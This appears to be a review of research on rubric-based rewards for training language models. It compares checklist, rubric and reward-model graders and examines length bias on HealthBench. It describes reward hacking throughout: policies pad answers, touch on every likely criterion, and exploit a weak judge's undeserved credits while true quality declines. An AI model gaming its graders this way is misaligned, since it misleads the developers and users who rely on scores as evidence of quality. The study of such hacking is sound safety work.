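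The pairs are fixed before training begins, so the policy never gets a score for anything it writes later and cannot discover flaws in the judge by trial and error, as a GRPO policy can. The run was also short, at about 100 updates (two passes over roughly 52,000 pairs in batches of 1,024). Even if such a run showed no hacking, that would be weak evidence about longer reinforcement learning.

### A criterion against excess

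In early experiments, the models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which Viswanathan and colleagues suspected was reward hacking. An overview could score well because it can touch on every checklist item without doing the task. They therefore added one universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It rewards answers that address the request "without excessive or off-topic information" and in a tone that suits the context. They took the idea from earlier work, which had corrected a similar fault by adding three fixed instructions to a reward model.

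One such item can strongly affect the score on a short checklist, while a single item on conciseness counts for little in RubricHub's much longer lists. The checklist for the Spanish translation has only two other criteria, each with a weight of 100, so the universal criterion makes up a third of the total. Another user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. That checklist already gives 75 of its 420 points to leaving out irrelevant information and another 75 to conciseness. Adding the universal criterion raises the total to 520 points, of which 250 depend at least partly on leaving out unnecessary material.

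The paper includes no run without the universal criterion, so the criterion's effect on length is unknown. The judge's instructions also mention excessive and off-topic information every time it marks an item, whatever the item is about. The rubric-free judge used a nearly identical prompt. Both judges were therefore instructed against padding, so a difference between them can't show that checklists alone discourage it. The FORK experiments, a later comparison of rubric rewards with a holistic judge, tested universal criteria more directly.

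### Better at constraints, less clearly better at style

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with four other ways of choosing the preferred answer. Two were reward models trained on preferences, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the smaller ArmoRM. The third was the UltraFeedback method, in which the 72-billion-parameter judge rates every answer on the same four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty. In the fourth, the same judge gives each answer one overall score. They trained all the policies with DPO.

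Checklists worked best when users set explicit conditions. On FollowBench, which adds constraints to an instruction level by level, the starting model met all of them in 71.4% of cases on average. Checklist training raised this to 75.3%, while training on Skywork's choices lowered it to 69.5%. On IFEval, whose constraints a program can verify, checklists were the only feedback that improved the average. Similarly, in *OpenRubrics*, a rubric helped the judge most when the prompt contained a rule to check.

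Two further benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use more ordinary requests. Arena-Hard's style-controlled score corrects for formatting as well as length.

| Source of the preferred answers | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
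| Skywork | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 47.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |

Checklists improved all four scores, but Skywork improved each one more. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the checklist policy gained 0.9 points and scored below three of the four policies it was compared with. The claim in the paper's title holds for following constraints, but on general requests, training with the best reward model worked better than training with checklists after controlling for length or style.

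The gap between raw and length-corrected scores gives a rough clue to answer length. Before training, the correction raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.7 points, which is consistent with the model writing shorter answers than the benchmark's baseline. After checklist training it raised the score by only 0.9 points, and after Skywork training it lowered it by 3.3. This suggests that both policies became wordier, the Skywork policy much more so, which favours checklists. But the corrections for UltraFeedback and the judge without a checklist grew to 5.0 and 4.6 points, so training with those two graders may have shortened answers.

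The Arena-Hard results don't confirm the pattern. The correction lowered the starting model's score by 8.5 points, the checklist policy's by 6.2 and the Skywork policy's by 4.8, so Skywork appears to have reduced the dependence on style the most. A table of mean lengths would have settled the question.

A second set of runs began from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Checklist training lowered its style-controlled Arena-Hard score from 24.1 to 21.6. When the researchers used only the judge, without the verification programs, the score rose to 27.1. They call the gains on these two benchmarks modest but consistent, which fits the instruction-tuned model's results better than the base model's.

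### Rubrics as the reward itself

Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores directly as the reward in GRPO, so the judge marked new answers from the policy at every update. They published the study, *Rubrics as Rewards*, at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They worked at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has some commercial interest in rubrics. Scale AI has also published unfavourable evidence, including the 2026 study of reward hacking by Mahmoud and colleagues, which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*.

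The training data consist of about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, each working from reference answers. The average rubric has 7.5 criteria, far fewer than in RubricHub's medical lists. In one example, a user gives a patient's weight and blood values and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrection.

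The table applies the weights from the additive runs to two invented answers. One is only "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours." The other works through the formula and the patient's values, warns against overcorrection, and recommends 400 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer, right dose | Long answer, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | met | not met |
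| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 (essential) | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 (important) | not met | met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 (important) | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 (important) | not met | met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 (optional) | not met | met |
| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning its risks | 0.9 (pitfall) | met | met |
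| Reward | | 0.36 | 0.81 |

A doctor may well want to see the working, so some of the extra credit is deserved, but the answer to the user's question accounts for less than a fifth of the reward, and most of the rest goes to explanation.

The instructions for writing rubrics also favour longer responses. Each pitfall has to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which means many nominally negative criteria penalise omissions, and the policy avoids the penalty by writing more. Conciseness is an optional criterion, included only "if brevity is valued".

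The policy, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained for 300 updates with a limit of 3,584 tokens. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and later graded the finished policies on HealthBench, so a habit it wrongly rewarded during training could also inflate the evaluation scores. OpenAI's own grader for the benchmark is GPT-4.1, according to the health-technology site HTN.

### Where the gains came from

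The best rubric policy beat the one trained with the holistic judge (Direct-Likert) by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative. On Scale AI's website, Gunjal and colleagues reported a 28% HealthBench gain for the first version, from 24.9 to 31.9 points out of 100.

The headline percentages came from implicit aggregation, which gave the best results, so they are not evidence about the additive rewards that most later studies use. Additive aggregation also beat the untrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, but Gunjal and colleagues found its fixed weights brittle. *ProRubric* later tested whether implicit aggregation changes the effect of length.

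An ablation separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. It uses policies trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Holistic judge | 23.9 |
| Holistic judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Implicit rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Implicit rubric, written by physicians | 34.8 |
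| Implicit rubric, written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the holistic judge a good answer to compare with accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the last, and the rubric adds the other 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpassed the judge with a reference, but that lead is 0.3 points on a thousand prompts, which is too small to be strong evidence. Much of the rubric's advantage over a holistic judge therefore came from information about what a good answer contains, and a rubric is one way to supply that information.

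A variant with the same four criteria for every prompt is more relevant to length, because a quarter of its reward was for conciseness. The rest was split equally among correctness, completeness and practical usefulness. This variant did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires, which is probably true. But a policy rewarded for brevity would also lose points on a test that rewards coverage, even if its answers were better for the reader. Distinguishing the two explanations would require answer lengths or judging without rubrics.

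The results for other rubric designs are ambiguous in the same way. Training on essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that richer criteria lead to better learning, but training on a longer list also teaches the policy to mention more. Leaving out the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. They suggest this may be because it is hard for one model to predict another's worst mistakes.

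Rubrics as Rewards also reports that rubrics help smaller judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the rubric policy scored 26.7% and the Likert policy 22.0%, a gain of 4.7 points. The gain was 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, so it does not shrink steadily as judges grow.

In a separate test without any training, judges of every size chose the better of two medical answers more often when they had a rubric. OpenAI's o3 had made the worse answer by degrading a good one, and several of the suggested ways to do this remove material, such as safety warnings, dosages or step-by-step instructions. The better answer may therefore often have been the longer one, in which case a judge that favoured longer answers would have done well. The test has no equivalent of RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has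 the more elaborate style.

### HealthBench with length taken out

HealthBench scores an answer by dividing the points for the criteria it meets by the maximum possible, according to HTN's report of OpenAI's description. It considers response length as part of communication quality, but its many criteria that ask for specific content still give long answers an advantage. OpenAI now acknowledges this. In April 2026 it published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the testing of that model, and since then it has reported adjusted scores for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, a related test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot.

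To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with length. The adjustment is linear. If $S$ is the raw score on a scale of 0 to 100 and $\ell$ the mean length of the answers in characters, then

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - b\,\frac{\ell - 2000}{500}.$$

The coefficient $b$ is 2.99 for HealthBench, so every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000 lowers the score by about three points. Answers below 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2, and its answers averaged 4,222 characters. The deduction is 2.99 × 2,222 / 500, or 13.3 points, which leaves 50.9.

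| Model | Mean length (characters) | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1, which wrote the longest answers, falls from first place on the raw score to last. Anyone choosing a model for patients by raw score would have picked it.

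The coefficient is 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses only the physician-consensus criteria. Those criteria check the main decision, and extra text does little to raise scores on them. Most of the reward for length on HealthBench must therefore come from the conversation-specific criteria, which are also the closest in style to the rubrics used in training.

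Length adjustment can also raise the scores of models that write short answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3 Instant rises from 47.9 to 49.6 because its answers average 1,724 characters. In the August update in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant by 52.1 to 50.9 even before adjustment, with answers about a fifth shorter, so a higher score doesn't require more text. OpenAI does not disclose in the card what reward it used, so the result isn't evidence for rubric training.

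This linear correction is crude. It would give an empty answer a 12-point bonus, so the adjusted score would be risky to use as a training reward. The slope also reflects how scores change when OpenAI's models write more or less on the same question. A policy trained on rubrics may gain more points per extra sentence, in which case the adjustment would be too small.

Applying the formula to the policies of Gunjal and colleagues would require their response lengths, but it still gives a sense of scale. At three points per 500 characters, the first version's gain of seven points corresponds to about 1,200 characters, or roughly 200 words. The rubric's 4.2-point lead over the judge with a reference answer corresponds to 700 characters. The token limit left ample room for differences of that size. Length could also have made the rubric's lead look too small, because holistic judges favour long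 answers. If the Direct-Likert policy wrote longer responses, adjusting for length would widen the rubric's lead.

GPQA-Diamond avoids the problem because the policy earns credit only for choosing the right option. The researchers averaged ten runs and shuffled the options each time. The 7% gain is modest. If the baseline had answered a third of the 198 questions correctly, the gain would amount to about five more correct answers. It still suggests the policy learned something besides pleasing a judge. But this policy trained on the science rubrics, while the one tested on HealthBench trained on the medical rubrics, so the gain in science can't establish that the medical answers improved for any reason other than length.

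## Rubrics against a Bradley-Terry reward model: the Chasing the Tail experiments

The two July papers compared rubrics with reward models that other developers had trained on other data, or with holistic judges that used no preference data, so the graders differed in more than form. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a controlled test. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and labelled the preference pairs for the Bradley-Terry reward model, and the researchers used each grader to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The paper, largely from Scale AI and published at ICLR 2026, is the most direct evidence that a rubric reward can produce a better policy than a reward model learned from preferences. However, the advantage depended heavily on how the researchers refined the rubrics, and the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

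The "tail" in the title is the small share of answers with the highest quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that a grader's mistakes on these answers cause most of the harm.

### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the probability that the starting model $\pi_0$ gives to each answer by an exponential factor:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

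At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for a reward of 0.9 is 55 times that for a reward of 0.5. Lowering $\beta$ moves the policy further from its starting point and closer to the responses the grader scores highest.

To work out what a faulty grader does to this policy, Zhang and colleagues place every answer on a scale of true quality from 0 to 1, with the starting model's answers spread evenly along it. An answer at 0.8 is then better than 80% of what the starting model writes, and the trained policy's average quality equals its win rate over the starting model. The grader's score depends only on true quality. It may put answers in the wrong order, but the scores must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, and the win rate is

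$$W = \int_0^1 q(s)\, p(s)\, ds, \qquad p(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

Here $s$ is a score from the grader, $q(s)$ is the true quality of the answers that receive it, and $p(s)$ is the weight of those answers in the trained policy's output. This weight grows so fast with the score that at $\beta = 1/30$, 95% of the policy's answers come from the grader's top-scoring tenth. The grader's errors on the other answers hardly matter, because the policy rarely produces them.

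The table applies the formula to four imaginary graders. Reversing a group means giving its best answer the lowest score and its worst answer the highest.

| Grader | Win rate at KL 0.3 (%) | At KL 1.3 | At KL 2.4 | At KL 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders all answers correctly | 71.9 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 99.0 |
| Reverses the worst 10% | 71.9 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 99.0 |
| Reverses the best 10% | 71.8 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 91.0 |
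| Reverses all but the best 10% | 45.5 | 64.2 | 92.5 | 99.0 |

Mixing up the order of the worst tenth of answers does no visible damage. A grader that ranks the bottom nine-tenths backwards makes the policy worse at first, but the policy eventually matches one trained with a perfect grader because the top tenth is still ranked correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training.

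The grader that reverses only the best tenth looks almost perfect early on. Its policy's win rate peaks at about 92.5%, near a KL divergence of 2.3, and then falls towards 90% while the grader's own score keeps rising, as in the learned reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. With only the best 5% reversed, the win rate peaks at 96.3%, at a divergence of about 3.0, and still declines towards 95%. In this theory, a more accurate grader delays over-optimisation and makes it milder, but preventing it would require a grader that reverses nothing at the top.

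Giving the best answers equal scores does less harm than ranking them in reverse. If every answer in the top tenth received the same score, the win rate would level off at 95% instead of falling, because nothing would push the policy towards the worse answers in that group. The theorem does not cover such ties, although Zhang and colleagues name ties between great and excellent answers as a weakness of rubrics. If quality does fall late in a rubric run, the rubric is probably scoring some answers above better ones, not just failing to tell them apart.

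The theorem doesn't cover length bias either. Its score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always score the same, whereas a grader that favours length scores the padded one higher. The general lesson may well still apply, since optimisation favours whichever answers the grader scores highest. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a rubric to handle padding better than a reward model does.

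### Learning from stronger models

A grader needs examples of the best answers to rank them, but the starting model rarely writes any. If it writes two answers to a prompt, there is only a 1% chance that both are in the top 10% of its own answers. Stronger models can easily supply excellent answers, but those answers are off-policy, meaning they come from a different model than the one being trained.

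This is a problem for a Bradley-Terry model, which learns only from the differences within each pair. Suppose two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both give the right diagnosis, and the preferred one has a neater closing summary. The reward model can lower its loss by scoring neat summaries higher, but it learns nothing about wrong diagnoses from this pair. A weaker policy's answers may differ mainly in whether the diagnosis is right, so the reward model would then score them on the wrong feature.

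A rubric uses the strong answers only as a source of criteria. The criterion "Identifies cavernous sinus thrombosis as the most likely diagnosis" gives the same credit to Gemini and to a small Qwen model, however they phrase the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe rubrics as insensitive by design to the artifacts of off-policy examples. This seems fair for a criterion about a diagnosis, but one that asks for a certain format or an extra explanation could reward the stronger model's habits.

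Refinement starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone, giving each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The procedure scores a pool of strong answers with this rubric and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for what distinguishes them and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria. The next round uses the new rubric to choose another pair. RubricHub's final stage, by contrast, can only add criteria.

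One medical prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye who now has chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein channel behind the eyes, and both earn 18 of 20 points. GPT-4.1 then adds rubric criteria worth 2 points for stating that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis, 1 for noting that the clot can affect other cranial nerves, and 3 for avoiding a wrong main diagnosis, and raises the weight for mentioning antibiotics from 1 to 2. The answers now score 25 and 22 out of 27, a difference of 0.11 in reward.

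The imaging criterion is a clear improvement, because the scan is an urgent next step that the second answer left out. The nerve criterion is more doubtful, because the first answer earned that point even though the version in the paper names only one affected nerve. Either the paper shortened the answer or the judge marked it wrongly. Both criteria that separate the answers reward mentioning something, and no item in the refined list would lower an answer's score for adding unnecessary facts.

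The instructions for writing rubrics have the same tendency. They call for a separate criterion for every element of a perfect response, including supporting details and reasoning, though they warn against a list made up entirely of items such as "the response mentions A". Zhang and colleagues classified the changes that refinement made to the health rubrics. The largest group, at 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications. Another 11.7% moved the focus from superficial to substantive qualities, which should reduce the reward for polish without substance. Penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%, and only 0.5% concerned communication quality or tone.

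### The training comparison

Chasing the Tail trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts. In the rubric runs, GPT-4.1-mini graded 16 answers per prompt in each of two passes through the data, or about 160,000 answers in all. The KL coefficient was 0.01 and the length limit was 3,584 tokens. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers on 1,000 new prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family that reasons before answering. The policy was also evaluated on HealthBench.

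Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reward model. For each prompt, they collected one pair of answers from the starting policy and another from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked GPT-4.1 which answer in each pair was better. They trained one version of the reward model on the starting policy's pairs, one on the Gemini pairs, and one on both. They then trained the policies with the same GRPO settings as in the rubric runs.

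In the rubric names below, a "great" pair of answers comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a "good" pair comes from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The "diverse" version uses pairs selected from the answers of 16 leading models.

| Reward | Win rate over Qwen3-8B (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, the policy's own answers | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, Gemini's answers | 22.4 | 28.0 |
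| Bradley-Terry, both | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Initial rubric, written from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined with one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Rubric refined with one great pair | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Rubric refined with four great pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Rubric refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 |

The initial rubric, similar to what a developer would get by asking a model for criteria, lost to the ordinary reward model by five points in win rate and roughly tied with it on HealthBench. One round of refinement with great answers made the two rewards about equal. Rubrics beat the reward model on both measures only after four rounds. The best rubric led the best reward model by 3.7 points in win rate, which is less than two standard errors for a test of 1,000 prompts if the two results are independent. Its lead of nearly five points on HealthBench is more convincing.

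The reward models behaved as Zhang and colleagues had predicted. The policy did worse on both measures when the reward model was trained only on Gemini's answers than when it was trained on the policy's own answers. Combining the two sets raised the win rate by 3.9 points and left the HealthBench score unchanged. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra data taught the reward model superficial features that please a judge. They don't identify the features, which could include length, formatting or confident wording.

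The comparison still favours the rubric in some respects. The reward model is small and was trained on only 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and ten passes over so few examples may have led it to memorise some of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other developers have trained successful reward models on up to 20 million samples. During training, the rubric runs relied on GPT-4.1-mini, presumably a more capable model than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and on criteria distilled from the best available answers. As in *Rubrics as Rewards*, some of the gain probably comes from that information rather than from the checklist format. In the checklist study, the large Skywork reward model did better than the rubric on general requests, so this result may not extend to the strongest reward models.

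Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with rubrics on general and financial prompts, but without a reward model for comparison. Refining the rubrics with great and diverse pairs raised the win rate from 31.3% to 39.7% on one general set, from 29.7% to 35.1% on another, and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance. On the first general set, supervised training on Gemini's answers reached 35.9%, well above the initial rubric's 31.3%. Rubric quality therefore seems to matter more than the decision to use a rubric.

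A separate check supports the theory about the tail. Rubrics refined with great pairs agreed more often with GPT-4.1's preferences among high-scoring answers, while those refined with good pairs improved more among low-scoring ones. The great pairs also led to better policies, as the formula predicts, although they may also have added better medical content to the rubrics.

### Delay or prevention

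The table above compares the policies only at the end of training, so it can't show whether or when the Bradley-Terry policy began to exploit its reward. A policy with a lower final score may have peaked earlier and then declined, or it may have learned more slowly from a weaker signal.

Zhang and colleagues extended the training in health and finance and tracked the results over time. They report that refining rubrics with better and more diverse answers mitigated over-optimisation. This comparison was among rubrics, so it shows that some rubrics hold up better than others, but not how quickly the reward model breaks down. It therefore does not establish that rubric rewards in general resist over-optimisation longer than learned reward models.

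A milder decline also doesn't mean that rubrics prevent reward hacking. The rubric is fixed once training starts, while the policy keeps changing, and the rubric was refined only by comparing answers that existed before training. Sixteen leading models may never write the kind of answer that a small policy finds after a hundred thousand attempts, such as a page that touches on every likely criterion but makes few definite claims. A rubric that ranks the leading models' answers perfectly could still rank that page too high.

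### Could padding explain the wins?

GPT-4.1 preferred the policies trained with refined rubrics, and those policies also scored higher on HealthBench. The experiment doesn't show whether their answers were shorter, longer or less padded than those of the reward-model policies. Zhang and colleagues report neither average lengths nor length-controlled win rates, and the limit of 3,584 tokens left room for answers of several pages.

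GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the preference pairs and picked the winners at the end, so the judge is not independent of the graders. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, following Gao and colleagues, so that disagreement between the source of the training signal and the final judge would not confound the results. This is reasonable for comparing rubrics with each other, and fair to the reward model, whose labels also come from GPT-4.1. But it can hide a bias towards length. If GPT-4.1 favours thorough-looking answers, both rewards can inherit that bias, and the final evaluation can then count the result as quality.

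The judge is instructed not to let length influence its verdict. If it followed this instruction perfectly, an answer with three useless paragraphs would do as well as the same answer without them. Otherwise it would probably favour the padded answer, given the known bias of holistic judges. Either way, the win rate would not fall because padding had made an answer tiresome to read.

HealthBench offers a partial check, since GPT-4.1 did not write its criteria. Empty phrases and bold type should add little to a HealthBench score, so the 5.1 points gained from refinement are unlikely to come from style alone. But covering more topics does raise the score. By OpenAI's estimate of three points per 500 characters, about 850 extra characters would produce the same gain, and about 800 would account for the lead over the reward model trained on the policy's own answers. The estimate may not fit a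 Qwen policy, but these are modest amounts of text to add when the reward gives credit for each additional item.

Some of the rubrics do reward brevity. In one prompt, the user asks which test would confirm the suspected infection in a sewer worker with fever, jaundice and kidney failure. One criterion requires the response to be "concise and focused on the diagnostic aspect", without unrelated details about treatment. A policy trained on many such criteria might well learn to leave out unnecessary details. Zhang and colleagues don't say how often such criteria occur or how much weight they carry, and the refined rubric for the girl with the eye infection doesn't include one.

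## Rubric scores up, overall quality down: the Scale AI study of 2026

None of the three studies from 2025 reported how long the trained models' answers were. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose study Scale AI published on 12 May 2026, measured length and had judges who didn't see the rubric compare the trained policy with the base model (the policy before rubric training). They also measured judge error separately from the effects of an incomplete rubric, which a more accurate judge can't fix.

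### Four training runs and a panel of judges

All four main runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO with an additive reward. Two trained on about 12,500 medical prompts from RubricHub and two on about 19,800 scientific ones, all for five passes through the data. The two runs in each subject differed only in the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a later open-weight OpenAI model. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still train with weak ones.

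Mahmoud and colleagues chose the two after testing several candidates on the base model's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject. They compared each candidate's verdicts with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The "wrongly credited" columns show the share of all criteria that the candidate marked as met but the panel did not.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine (%) | Wrongly credited, medicine (%) | Agreement, science (%) | Wrongly credited, science (%) |
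|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (not used in training) | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

The weaker judges erred mostly by giving undeserved credit. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly denied credit for 4.4%. Undeserved credit is also the more dangerous error in training, because GRPO reinforces the answers that receive it.

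Medical and scientific experts had labelled about 3,200 verdicts per subject in a separate set of answers. Measured against these labels, with passes and failures weighted equally, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts' labels therefore support the ranking of the two training judges, but the gap is only four to six points. The panel members agreed with one another on 95 to 97% of criteria in the base model's answers, but this agreement may partly reflect shared blind spots.

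### Measuring exploitation of the judge

To see what the policy was learning from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated it every 25 updates on 300 test prompts per subject. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. For a criterion $k$ of prompt $i$ with weight $w_{i,k}$, let $N_{i,k}$ equal 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the last checkpoint, and let $J_{i,k}$ equal 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is then

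$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}.$$

In an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a small child with vomiting and diarrhoea.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at update 100 | Credited at update 125 | Panel members who agree at update 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs of dehydration | 9 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Recommends rehydration fluid and says how much to give | 6 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
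| Advises against anti-diarrhoea medicine | 5 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 8 | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |

The advice about the doctor doesn't count, because the policy had already earned that credit. The three new credits have a combined weight of 20. The answer recommends the fluid but doesn't give an amount, so the whole panel rejects that credit, and the exploitation rate is 6/20, or 30%. One panel member accepts a vague warning about medicines, so that credit isn't counted as exploited. With a majority vote, the rate would have been 55%, so the published rates are probably low.

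With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The panel's reward for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250, then fell to 0.36 by update 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising.

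Part of the exploitation rate is ordinary misgrading that would occur without training. The panel credited the base model with about 29% of the medical rubric weight. If GPT-4o-mini made its usual errors on such answers, just under a third of the credits it gave would be wrong. The same estimate for GPT-OSS-120B is about 16%, close to the rate in the actual run. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different sets of prompts. They suggest that the policy learned to exploit the weak judge, and that much of the exploitation rate under the strong judge was ordinary grading error. The rate is also a share, so it can rise simply because real improvements have become rare.

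HealthBench is an outside check, though it also uses rubrics. The weakly judged policy rose from 21.4 to 29.3 points at update 200, then fell to 27.7. The paper describes this drop as a quarter of the gain, but its scores give about a fifth. The strongly judged policy reached 31.9 at update 350 and ended at 31.6.

### Three ways in which the judge goes wrong

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, such as naming the rehydration fluid but not the amount. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, such as an explanation when the answer gave just the recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related concept or a mention of the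 general topic in place of the specific claim.

The grading instructions tell the judge to reject an answer that meets only part of a criterion, so many of these errors are failures to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that earlier work on judge errors and rubric design overlooks what makes judges vulnerable. It tests this by planting known biases in a judge.

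A judge that accepts a passing mention rewards the policy for mentioning more things, even though none of the three errors is itself a preference for length. Answers grew the most in the policies trained with the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 times with the strong judge. The medical figure might have been higher without the limit of 2,000 tokens, because a 4.1-fold increase from about 2,100 characters gives roughly 8,500, which is close to that limit at four or five characters per token.

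Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell, without an expensive panel, when to stop training. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The gap tracked the panel's reward closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. But the panel's reward is also a rubric score, so the gap can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric. Under the strong judge, it kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the answers were getting worse in other respects.

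### Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to test whether small policies exploit a judge only because they have few better ways to raise their reward. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at both sizes, though the larger policies received higher rewards from the panel. The panel's reward peaked at update 250 for the smallest policy, update 200 for the middle one, and update 400 for the largest. Update 400 was the last checkpoint, so the largest policy's run may have ended before any decline began.

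This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference to how far a policy exploited a learned reward model. The scale comparison is evidence that a larger model doesn't avoid judge error, though it uses only the weak judge. It covers rewards and exploitation rates, not length or rubric-free quality, so it doesn't show whether model size affects padding.

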